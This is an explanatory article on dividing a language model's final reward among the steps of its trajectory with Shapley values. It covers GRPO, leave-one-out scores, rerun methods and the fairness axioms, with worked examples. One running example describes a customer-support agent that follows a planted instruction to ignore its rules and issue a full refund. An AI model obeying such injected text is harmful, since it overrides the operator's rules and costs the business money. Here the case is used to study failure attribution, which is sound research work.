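# Shapley values for dividing an outcome among the steps of a language model's trajectory

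## Background: one final score and many steps

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions brought about a result. It arises whenever a large language model learns from long attempts at a task. The model may write thousands of words of reasoning, or take dozens of actions with software tools, before the attempt is scored, and the score is often a single number. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint result among the participants who produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 for the players of a cooperative game. Since 2025 researchers have also applied it to pieces of a model's output, giving each piece a share of the final score so that training can treat useful and useless pieces differently.

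### How one score trains a whole attempt

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, and these probabilities together make up its policy. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A rollout is a run of the model to the end of the task, from the start or from some chosen point. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the prompt, the model's reasoning and actions, and any replies from tools.

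The final score can come from different sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats every token in this setting as an action, with the reward model's score arriving only at the last token. (The model also receives a small penalty at each token for straying from its starting point, but that penalty carries no information about the task.) In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. For agents, meaning models that act through tools, *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a series of turns, each with some thinking, an action such as a tool call, and the resulting observation. The last turn ends in an answer, and the whole trajectory receives a single score of 1 or 0, called the outcome reward.

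A training algorithm has to turn the outcome reward into an update for every token the model wrote. One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It samples a group of trajectories for the same task and subtracts the group's average reward from each trajectory's reward to get that trajectory's "advantage". Suppose a model tries an algebra problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct trajectory has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Some versions, including the one in *DRACO* (2026), also divide by the spread of rewards in the group, which rescales the advantages without changing which tokens receive them. GRPO then multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the trajectory's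 advantage, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely in its context and a negative one makes it less likely. Tool replies are excluded because the model did not write them, as *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies.

Training weights every token in an attempt by the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem, though it follows almost directly from the formula. As a result, if an attempt succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, training reinforces the preamble and the filler exactly as much as that step.

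*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. GRPO gave every action in one trajectory an advantage of −2.50. In another trajectory, which succeeded despite an unnecessary detour, it gave every action +7.50, including the detour. GiGPO, a finer-grained method that compares actions across trajectories passing through the same state, did worse and gave the detour the highest advantage of all, +8.10. Finer-grained methods can therefore still credit the wrong actions.

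Uniform credit does more harm in longer trajectories. Much of its error cancels when averaged over enough trajectories, because filler that appears as often in failures as in successes is pushed down about as much as up. The remaining error is noise, which grows with the number of steps. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the length of a typical answer to a grade-school mathematics problem as about 500 tokens, and the average for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the AIME 2025 competition as about 23,000. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang judges that uniform credit works reasonably well for single-response reasoning but breaks down for agents, where a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The survey estimates that the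 signal per action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns, but this figure comes from a scaling argument, so it is better evidence that the signal weakens with length than of how much it weakens.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, gives each token its own advantage instead of assigning credit uniformly. It trains a second network to estimate the state value, which is the expected future reward from a given point of the trajectory under the current policy, and calculates advantages from the differences between these estimates. But the network must produce a reliable estimate at every position across thousands of tokens, which Zhang describes as notoriously difficult. GRPO became attractive partly because it does not need this network.

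### Moving the reward to earlier steps

Reward redistribution replaces the single final reward with rewards at earlier steps that add up to the same total. Each reward goes to a segment, a contiguous stretch of the trajectory that can be as short as a token or as long as a whole turn.

Adding up to the right total is a weak requirement. An equal split meets it but gives no information about which steps mattered. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) is more informative. It trains a network to predict the final return from an incomplete trajectory and credits each step with the change in that prediction. If the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.7 after an action, that action receives 0.4 of credit. Many other divisions also add up to the right total, so choosing among them requires a further principle.

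### Players, coalitions and the Shapley value

Shapley's principle comes from games in which people gain by working together. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) defines such a game by a finite set of players and a function v. Any group of players S is a coalition, and v(S) is the amount its members can obtain without the others. The question is what each player should receive when everyone takes part.

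A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in v when that player joins, and it usually depends on who is already there. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives an example in which some players own a left glove and others a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose one left-glove owner and two right-glove owners enter a room one by one. Whoever completes the pair adds a dollar, and the other two add nothing. The left-glove owner completes the pair unless she arrives first, so she completes it in four of the six possible orders. Each right-glove owner completes it in only one. If each player is paid their average contribution over the six orders, the left-glove owner gets about 67 cents and the others get about 17 cents each.

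That average is the Shapley value. For n players,

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

where the sum runs over all n! orders π, and P with its two indices stands for the set of players who come before player i in that order. Many orders place the same set of players before i, and they all produce the same marginal contribution, so one can group them:

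$$\phi_i=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{k!\,(n-1-k)!}{n!}\sum_{\substack{|S|=k\\ i\notin S}}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and the inner sum covers every coalition of k players that leaves out i. (N will stand for the set of all players.) The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S precede i. Those members can be ordered in k! ways before i, and the remaining players in (n−1−k)! ways after. The two formulas always give the same result. Shapley proved that this value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of fairness axioms, which give it much of its appeal.

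Shapley values can be applied to a trajectory by treating each segment as a player. A coalition S is then a subset of the segments, and its value v(S) is the score, or expected score, with only those segments present. A state value is measured at a point in time and includes everything before it, whereas a coalition can have gaps, such as a first and third step with nothing in between. The coalition's value depends on what we choose to fill the gaps with. Cao and colleagues use blank space and score the result with the reward model.

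### Three segments, worked in full

Suppose a model solves a word problem in three segments. Segment 1 sets up an equation, segment 2 solves it and segment 3 checks the solution. Let v(S) be the probability that the model reaches the right answer when only the segments in S are available to it. The numbers are invented for the purpose:

| Segments kept | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
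|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With the prompt alone, the model's chance of success is 0.2. Adding the equation raises it to 0.4. Adding only the solving step doesn't help, and neither does adding only the check. Adding both the equation and the solving step raises the chance to 0.8, which is much more than their separate effects would suggest.

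Three segments can join in six orders. Take the order 2, 3, 1. Segment 2 arrives first and leaves the chance at 0.2, so it adds nothing. Segment 3 raises it from 0.2 to 0.4 and segment 1 from 0.4 to 1.0, for contributions of 0.2 and 0.6. The same procedure fills in the other rows:

| Order of joining | Segment 1 adds | Segment 2 adds | Segment 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
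| 1, 3, 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| **Shapley value (total ÷ 6)** | **0.4** | **0.3** | **0.1** |

The subset form gives the same result with less writing. For three players the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when it has two. Segment 1 adds 0.2 to the empty set, 0.6 to segment 2, 0.2 to segment 3 and 0.6 to segments 2 and 3 together, so its value is

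0.2 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.4.

The three values sum to 0.8, although the complete solution succeeds with probability 1. The remaining 0.2 is the model's chance of success without any of the segments, so it isn't credited to them. Each row of the table starts at 0.2 and ends at 1.0, so its contributions sum to 0.8, and so do the averages. Cao and colleagues set the value of the empty coalition to zero, which divides the entire reward among the segments.

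### Two cheaper scores on the same numbers

A segment's leave-one-out score is how much removing it from the complete trajectory lowers the expected outcome. Removing segment 1 lowers the chance of success from 1.0 to 0.4, removing segment 2 also lowers it to 0.4, and removing segment 3 lowers it to 0.8. A segment's prefix gain is how much adding it to only the segments before it changes the expected outcome. Here the chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.4 with segment 1, to 0.8 with segment 2, and to 1.0 with segment 3.

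| | Segment 1 (set up) | Segment 2 (solve) | Segment 3 (check) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Prefix gain | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The leave-one-out scores add up to far more than the 0.8 to be divided. The equation and the solution depend on each other, so removing either one destroys what they achieve together, and both scores include the full loss. One can shrink the scores until they sum to 0.8, but that extra step has no justification of its own.

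Prefix gains have the correct sum because they are the first row of the table of orders. Each prefix gain is a segment's marginal contribution in one of the six orders, the order in which the model wrote the text. RUDDER's credits are prefix gains computed from a trained network's forecasts. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* estimates the same kind of quantity by restarting the model from the start and the end of a selected segment and comparing how often the continuations succeed.

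The methods disagree about which segment matters most in this example. The equation has the highest Shapley value, the solving step has the highest prefix gain, and the leave-one-out scores are tied. There is a decent case for the prefix gain, because text is written in one order. The model already had the equation when it wrote the solution, and writing the solution raised the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The Shapley value also averages over situations that never occurred, such as a solution written before its equation. But when two steps help more together than separately, the prefix gain credits all of the extra benefit to the later step. The equation gets 0.2 for its own early effect and nothing for making the solution possible, while the Shapley value divides the extra benefit between them.

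Computing Shapley values takes more evaluations than computing leave-one-out scores or prefix gains. In the example, Shapley values require all eight coalition values, while the other two methods require four each. With 20 segments, Shapley values require 1,048,576 coalition values and the other methods require 21 each.

### From economics to training

Shapley's examples in 1967 were landlords, peasants and glove traders. In machine learning, the value first gained a following as a way to explain predictions. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated a model's input features as the players and defined v(S) as the prediction expected when only the features in S are known. The Shapley values then add up to the difference between the actual output and a base value, which is the prediction with no features known. Lundberg and Lee list three earlier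 methods built on Shapley's equations. Their contribution was to show that these and three other popular methods all produce explanations of the same additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values satisfy a small set of desirable properties.

Researchers then applied Shapley values to language models, again mostly to explain them. Cao and colleagues cite work that uses the values to interpret model outputs, assess the value of prompts, prune models and select training data. Using Shapley values as rewards for segments of generated text dates from 2025, when Cao and colleagues introduced their method, SCAR, and Koo and colleagues produced their work at about the same time. SCAR gives each segment's Shapley value as a reward at the segment's last token, replacing some or all of the reward that would otherwise arrive at the end. Errors in the values matter more here than in explanation,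 because they change what the model writes next instead of just misleading a reader.

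## What it means to leave a step out

The Shapley formula takes the coalition values as given. This causes no problem in the glove market, because an owner who stays out of a coalition keeps her glove. The steps of a trajectory are harder to separate, because the model read each step before writing the next. A trajectory with a step missing never happened, so whoever computes its value has to decide what replaces the missing step and whether the later steps can change in response, and these two decisions largely determine the result.

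Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. In a simplified version, the agent writes a polite opening, decides to grant the refund, and calls the tool that pays it. The outcome counts as 1 because the refund went out, so the shares are shares of blame. Suppose that the model would grant the refund in 30% of fresh attempts, that it always carries out its decision, and that the wording of the opening makes no difference. Four procedures from the literature then give these divisions:

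| Step | Blank the missing steps | Redraw the missing steps | Redraw, and let later steps react | Trace dependencies in the recorded run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Decision | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Refund call | 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Sum** | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

No procedure gives the decision more than half of the total, although most people would blame it. Every column uses the same Shapley formula, so the results differ only because the coalition values do.

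### Blanking the missing text

SCAR, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses the simplest rule for leaving units out. It keeps the units in S in their original order and replaces the rest with empty spaces before the reward model scores the text. In one of their examples, a sentiment classifier supplies the reward for a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" before praising a "powerful and moving story". The words of the complaint receive negative credit, and "moving" receives +4.0, the largest share in the sentence.

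Blanking suits this task because the tone of a review is spread over many words, and the classifier can still detect it from the words that remain. It also takes little compute, since each coalition needs one pass through the reward model and the policy writes nothing new. Blanking measures how much the score depends on the presence of certain words, but not how those words affected the rest of the text, which stays exactly as the model wrote it. If a good plan in the first sentence led to a good ending, blanking the plan leaves the ending in place. A later sentence that begins "Substituting this into the second equation" also stays, even when "this" no longer refers to anything.

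A bigger problem is that a reward model learns from finished responses, so its training doesn't determine how it scores a response with missing pieces. Deleting "not" from "this is not good" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "good" leaves a fragment. The first change in score reflects the new meaning, but the second at least partly reflects the broken sentence, and the Shapley average mixes the two effects. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that partial sequences need care. They write that v(S) would ideally be the expected reward with the kept units fixed and the remaining units sampled from the current policy, and they present the blanks as a practical approximation.

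They set the value of the empty coalition, v(∅), to zero instead of the reward model's score for a blank response, which slightly shifts every segment's value. The Shapley formula subtracts v(∅)/n from each segment's value, so if a blank response would have scored b, using zero adds b/n to every segment regardless of content. With b = 2 and ten segments, each one gets an extra 0.2.

Cao and colleagues concede that their method assumes a reward model that can score partial sequences meaningfully, and that it may not suit rule-based checkers that judge only a final answer, as in mathematics. In the refund example, a program that looks for a refund call returns 1 for every coalition that includes the call and 0 for every other coalition, so the call receives all of the blame. Similarly, in a mathematical solution, the segment that states the answer would receive all of the credit and the derivation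 none, which would reproduce the original outcome reward at the end of the trajectory.

### Redrawing the missing steps

Shah built a tool to find which step of a failed agent run caused the failure. A coalition S is a set of steps whose recorded actions the tool keeps. The tool reruns the task from the start K times, forcing the recorded action at each step in S and letting the same model choose again at every other step, from the situation it now faces. The value v(S) is the fraction of these rollouts that fail. This comes close to the ideal that Cao and colleagues describe, with an agent's actions in place of units of text.

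In the refund example, holding nothing gives a bad outcome 30% of the time. Holding the decision raises this to 100%, because the call follows from it. Holding only the call does too, because the tool pays the refund whatever the model decided. Whichever of the two is held first therefore adds 0.7 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.35 across the possible orders. The opening adds nothing in any order.

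Shah calls it a category error to blame the step that issues the refund, since that step follows mechanically from a decision made one step earlier. But this coalition rule gives the refund step half of the blame, because it counts rollouts in which the agent decides against a refund and then issues one, which the model would never do. Similarly incoherent rollouts can arise wherever the tool forces a recorded step into a new situation. For example, if the model looks up a different order this time, the forced refund is still for the old one.

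Reasoning in text has the same difficulty. A model writes from left to right, so it fills an early gap without seeing the later steps that the coalition keeps. It might call the unknown y when those steps solve for x. One could show the model the text on both sides of the gap, but the later text often reveals the missing step. A model that sees "2x = 14, so x = 7" can reconstruct much of the equation that came before, so removing the equation would appear to have almost no effect on the outcome. Methods that insert or reorder reasoning steps also produce trajectories that the model would be unlikely to write.

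Redrawing also changes the meaning of the empty coalition, which becomes a completely fresh attempt instead of an attempt with no steps. A step's credit then depends only on how much better or worse it is than what the same model would usually have done at that point. If the model sets up a certain equation correctly every time, the equation gets a Shapley value of zero, even if the solution depends on it. This is odd as an explanation of why the solution worked, but it is reasonable for training, because a model that always takes the right step has nothing to learn about it. It resembles the way GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group.

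Shah also has a simpler, single-step measure, which keeps everything before step k and redraws step k and all that follows. Redrawing the polite opening also redraws the later decision, so the frequency of refunds falls from 100% to 30%, just as it does when the model redraws the decision itself. This makes the opening look as responsible as the decision. Shah therefore identifies the cause as the latest step whose redrawing still has a statistically clear effect. In the refund example that is the decision, since redrawing the call after it changes nothing. The rule works here, but it picks a single step and cannot share responsibility between two steps that cause a failure only together, which is why Shah also offers Shapley values.

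Reruns bring practical trouble. Models hosted by a provider can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of rounding and because the provider processes requests in batches of varying size. A difference between two reruns is therefore weak evidence of anything. Shah uses repeated rollouts with confidence intervals, and reports how often replayed actions match the recorded ones. (A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did replay exactly.)

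Tools with side effects are a harder limit, because running the refund agent hundreds of times against a live payment system would pay out hundreds of refunds. Shah puts such tools out of scope and uses mocked tools in the demonstrations. But a mock's usefulness depends on its replies, and redrawn steps will sometimes make requests that never came up in the recorded run.

### Keeping the recorded randomness

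In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) ask what would have happened in a particular run if some actions had been different and the luck had stayed the same. They developed the method for ordinary reinforcement learning and tested it in small environments, not on language models.

Their notation is easy to misread next to Shah's. They describe a coalition by a mask with one entry per step, and a 1 marks a step that they replace. In Shah's method the coalition consists of the steps that stay. Their coalition value is the recorded return minus the return after the replacements, so a mask of all zeros has value 0. Turning a game round in this way does not by itself change anyone's Shapley value. The difference lies in how they simulate the altered run:

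1. Start in the recorded first state.
2. At a marked step, draw an action from a baseline policy.
3. At an unmarked step, repeat the recorded action if the current state equals the recorded one. Otherwise draw an action from the current policy.
4. If both state and action match the record, reuse the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise let the environment produce new ones.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with five steps, marking steps 2, 4 and 5 for replacement. Step 1 is the same as in the recorded trajectory. The replacement at step 2 leads to a new state, so the agent has to choose again at step 3, even though that step isn't marked. At step 4 the agent happens to reach the recorded state, but the replacement there makes it leave the recorded trajectory again.

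Reusing recorded values keeps luck from affecting the comparison. In one environment, a bad first choice leads to a branch where a coin flip at step 2 decides the main reward and the rest of the 100 steps are irrelevant. If the flip is favorable, a simulation that replaces only a later action keeps the same flip, so the main reward doesn't change and the action gets no credit for it.

The procedure also removes the absurd refund. If the model redraws the decision and refuses, the situation at the next step no longer matches the record, so the procedure doesn't force the recorded call. If the model redraws only the call, it pays the refund again because it had already decided to, so the call receives no blame.

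Unfortunately, the harmless opening now receives 0.35. In a small grid world, two routes can lead to the same square, but a language model's state is usually everything written so far, so rewording the opening permanently puts the model in a new state. The model then has to make the decision again, and the new decision has a 70% chance of preventing the refund. Replacing the opening therefore has the same effect on the outcome as replacing the decision, so the two steps share the blame equally.

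This can be worked out in general for text, assuming that redrawn segments never match the recorded ones word for word and that replacements come from the model's own policy. Everything from the earliest replaced segment onwards is then new. Let g with index k be the prefix gain of segment k. That gain disappears as soon as one replaces any of the first k segments, no matter which, so the Shapley value divides it equally among them:

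$$\phi_t=\sum_{k=t}^{n}\frac{g_k}{k}$$

The three-segment word problem had prefix gains of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The equation now receives 0.2 + 0.4/2 + 0.2/3, or about 0.47, the solving step about 0.27 and the check about 0.07, compared with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 under the earlier coalition values. More worryingly, a first segment that contributes nothing receives the same credit as the segment after it.

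This error averages out over many attempts. In the 30% of attempts where the model grants the refund, the opening gets 0.35, and in the other 70% it gets −0.15, so its average is zero. The opening's share is therefore noise rather than bias, but finer credit was supposed to reduce noise. There seems to be a trade-off, because keeping later steps fixed includes trajectories that could not have occurred, while letting them react gives an early step credit for chance events that came after it. A coarser description of the state, under which two polite openings count as the same, would help, but someone would have to supply it.

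### What the baseline changes

The baseline policy determines what a step's credit is measured against. Li and colleagues list three choices. With uniformly random actions, a step's value measures its contribution compared with random behaviour. With a fixed reference policy, it measures the improvement over that policy. With the model's own current policy, which they use in training, it measures whether the chosen action mattered compared with what that policy typically does.

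Li and colleagues show the effect in DoorKey, a 5×5 grid in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The best route takes 13 steps. When random actions replace the omitted steps, the credit is nearly uniform, because every step has to be right. It tapers off once the door is open, since a random agent may then reach the goal by chance. They also tried a baseline that walks the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls. This walker already makes the right moves after the door, so the steps there get almost no credit. The credit is split equally among picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the walker would not make. Neither division is wrong, because how much a step matters depends on what would have happened instead.

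The random baseline makes little sense for a language model, because random tokens would ruin any solution and make every step look vital. The current policy is the natural choice for training, but this baseline changes as the model improves. Using a fixed earlier version of the model keeps the baseline constant. As Li and colleagues say, all of these choices require a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which is possible with a copy of a code repository but not with an email that has already been sent.

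### Stand-ins for missing agents

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar substitution for teams of language models, where the players are whole agents rather than individual steps. In its example, a planner proposes an analysis, a database agent writes queries, and an analyst interprets the results. To score a coalition, the method replays the recorded conversation up to the first turn of an absent agent. From there, the present agents write new messages, while the absent ones follow a fixed baseline, such as doing nothing (a "no-op") or handing the turn to a frozen reference model.

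An agent's measured contribution can depend heavily on which of the two baselines replaces it. Suppose the full team scores 0.85. Replacing the database agent with a no-op leaves the analyst without data, and the score might fall to 0. Replacing it with a reference model that writes a decent query might lower the score only to 0.75. The agent's contribution when it joins the other two agents is then 0.85 against the no-op and 0.10 against the reference model. The first comparison shows whether the team needs anyone in that role, and the second shows whether this agent fills it better than a substitute would.

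Yang and colleagues state that the shares add up to the full system score. This holds only if a team made up entirely of stand-ins scores zero. That is a safe assumption when the stand-ins do nothing, but if they are reference models that score 0.6 as a team and the full system scores 0.85, the shares add up to only 0.25.

Having an agent do nothing is also the multi-agent equivalent of replacing a step with blank text. An analyst agent that has always received query results may invent some when none arrive, and its score then reflects how it copes with a missing teammate. Substituting a reference model avoids this because it still produces ordinary messages. Yang and colleagues keep the random seeds fixed during replay, but this controls randomness less well than keeping the recorded random outcomes, because the same seed produces different text once the prompt has changed. Their paper has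 no experiments, so it's unclear how much any of this matters in practice.

### Tracing dependencies without reruns

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object to reruns altogether. Reruns take a lot of compute and introduce random variation, and each change alters the context for every later agent. They instead derive coalition values from the one run that took place.

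The method starts from the statements in the final output that earn points under a scoring rubric. A language model acting as analyser traces each one back to the earlier statements it rests on, then to the statements behind those, and so on to the start. Each link in the resulting graph belongs to the agent that made it. The method uses the graph to find the smallest groups of agents whose contributions suffice for each scored statement. The value of a coalition is the total weight of the scored statements for which it contains such a group.

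In their five-agent example, A supplies background, B supplies the key evidence, C rewrites that evidence as a prompt, D summarises the material from A and B, and E writes the scored statement from B's evidence. The analyser may find two sufficient groups, {B, E} and {B, C, E}. The method drops the larger group because it contains the smaller one. B and E each get half the credit, and the others get none. The same reasoning applied to steps splits the credit for the refund between the decision and the call. The call depends on the decision, and the decision depends on the customer's message, which did not come from any of the agent's steps.

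This method creates no unnatural trajectories and doesn't need to run any tool twice. But it measures which content went into the output, not what would have happened without that content. If any agent would have found B's evidence, B still gets half the credit, whereas redrawing B's step would give it almost nothing. Conversely, Jiang and colleagues found agents that contributed little content but could bring down the whole system when someone corrupted their messages.

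They prove that their value equals the classical Shapley value when the outcome depends only on which agents take part, everything relevant is observable, and neither order nor later masking matters. Independent agents whose answers are simply combined can meet these conditions, but a chain of reasoning rarely will, because the order of its steps matters.

The method also depends on the analyser, which can miss support that is implicit, negated, hidden by later text or scattered over several paraphrases. When Jiang and colleagues removed the supporting content and reran the receiving agent, they confirmed 149 of 160 links, but this check cannot reveal links that the analyser never proposed. On 200 recorded workflows, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced graphs whose links overlapped by only about 6% on average. The resulting rankings of agents still correlated at 0.83,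 largely because the two models had cut the same reasoning into pieces of different sizes, and those differences shrink when credit is summed over a whole agent. Rankings of single reasoning steps may be less stable, because steps are much closer in size to the links than to whole agents.

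## What the axioms guarantee, and how joint effects are shared

Fixing the coalition values still leaves many ways to divide the total. Shapley's argument for his division is that no other one satisfies four conditions, the axioms. (He originally stated three, listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Shapley value*, because his version of efficiency also covered players who contribute nothing.)

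Efficiency requires the shares to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference in value between the complete trajectory and the empty one. In the three-segment word problem, that difference is 0.8, but the leave-one-out scores add up to 1.4, so they violate efficiency.

Symmetry requires equal shares for two interchangeable steps, meaning that each adds as much as the other to every coalition that contains neither. Suppose an agent looks up a price and a quantity in separate calls. If the answer depends on both in the same way, the two calls get equal credit, even though one came first.

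The null player axiom gives zero to a step that changes no coalition's value. A polite opening qualifies only if it makes no difference to the bare prompt, to the complete trajectory, or to anything in between. The axiom applies to the coalition values, not to the model behind them, as Rozenfeld (2024) points out in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*. If a model ignores an input that correlates with another, a common definition of v still gives the ignored input a nonzero share without breaking any axiom. Similarly, the procedure of Li and colleagues gave 0.35 of the blame to the harmless opening.

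When the outcome is the sum of two scores, such as 1 for a correct answer and −0.1 for bad formatting, additivity lets one divide each score among the steps separately and then add each step's shares. Likewise, if five graders score a trajectory, dividing their average score gives the average of the five divisions. But if a grader adds up the points and reports only whether the total reaches a pass mark, the divisions of the separate points no longer add up to the division of the pass-or-fail result.

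### From joint effects to a unique division

The proof that only one rule satisfies all four axioms is short, and it also shows what the rule does with steps that work together. It starts by breaking the coalition values into joint effects. The joint effect of a set of steps is whatever its coalition value contains beyond the effects of all its smaller subsets:

$$d(S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S} d(T)$$

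with d(∅) = v(∅). Economists call these quantities Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi. In the word problem, where segment 1 sets up an equation, segment 2 solves it and segment 3 checks the solution, they come to:

| Segments kept | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Joint effect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

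For segments 1 and 2, for example, the chance of success is 0.8. The prompt alone accounts for 0.2 and the equation alone for another 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 appears only when both are present. A coalition's value is the sum of the joint effects of all its subsets, and *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that every game has exactly one such breakdown.

Now treat each joint effect as a small game of its own, worth d(T) to any coalition that contains all of T and nothing to the rest. The steps outside T are null players in this game, so they get zero. The steps inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to d(T). Each member therefore gets d(T)/|T|. Additivity then lets us sum over all the small games, as *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) does in a few lines:

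$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

So the axioms permit at most one rule. The average over orders is that rule, because a joint effect appears when the last member of T joins, and each member is equally likely to be last in a random order.

In the word problem, segment 1 keeps its own 0.2 and gets half of the 0.4 it produces with segment 2, for a total of 0.4. Segment 2 gets the other half of that joint effect and half of the 0.2 it produces with segment 3, for a total of 0.3. Segment 3 gets the remaining 0.1. These values match those in the table of six orders.

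Leave-one-out gives every step in a set full credit for the set's joint effect, while the prefix gain gives all of that credit to whichever of those steps the model wrote last.

### When both steps are necessary, and when either is enough

Two extreme cases show the differences. In the first, a solution succeeds only if it contains both of two steps. In the second, the model derives the same answer twice, and either derivation would have been enough. In both cases, the outcome is 1 when both steps are present and 0 when neither is.

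| | Joint effects | Leave-one-out | Prefix gain | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps necessary | pair: 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Either step enough | each alone: 1, pair: −1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

The joint effect of −1 in the second row corrects for double counting, since each derivation is worth 1 alone and the two together are also worth 1. The Shapley value splits this correction equally, so each derivation gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

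When several steps are each necessary, their leave-one-out scores add up to more than the value of the outcome. A proof with 20 necessary steps would have scores adding up to 20, although the proof itself counts as 1. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use this case in their lecture slides (*The Shapley Value*) to show why no one can simply give players their marginal contributions: everyone is essential, so everyone would be owed everything. Shah describes the same problem in failed agent runs. When a failure requires two bad steps, testing each one while holding the other bad makes both look fully responsible, and their effects add up to about 2. Testing each one while the other is redrawn makes both look nearly irrelevant, and their effects add up to about 0.

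If two steps are redundant, leave-one-out gives credit to neither, because the answer stays the same when only one is removed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which removes reasoning steps to see whether a model's answer changes, acknowledges that its own test has this limitation. On grade-school mathematics, the test classified 91% of DeepSeek-R1's steps as necessary, but only 37% of a MiniMax model's. The paper considers the 37% consistent with about three parallel routes to the answer. That may be right, but the test would give a similar figure if most of the steps were padding.

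A group of near-copies is enough to cause the problem, even without perfect redundancy across the whole trajectory. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves a version of this for whole rollouts, using a coalition value that grows with the logarithm of the number of copies. With four identical rollouts and the simplest constants, the group is worth ln 5, or about 1.61. Each rollout has a Shapley value of about 0.40 but a leave-one-out score of only about 0.22, so the four leave-one-out scores add up to little more than half of the group's value.

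Averaging over coalitions avoids both failures because it measures each step's contribution alone and alongside other steps. *TracLLM* (2025), a method for tracing a model's output to passages in a long prompt, uses this in a proof. A passage contributes 1 if it joins first when any one of several passages is enough, or if it joins last when all of them are required. The Shapley average includes orders in which each passage joins first and orders in which it joins last, so every relevant passage gets a positive share in either case.

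*SkillShapley* (2026) offers some practical support for this. It credits the steps of "skills", the written procedures that agents follow. It ranked the steps by exact Shapley value, by leave-one-out score and by the effect of each step on its own, then deleted the highest-ranked ones. On all three tasks small enough for exact values, performance fell fastest under the Shapley ranking. This makes sense if some steps can do each other's job, because leave-one-out ranks such steps near the bottom, so they stay in place. But the test only shows that Shapley values predict the damage from deleting several steps together, which is close to what they measure.

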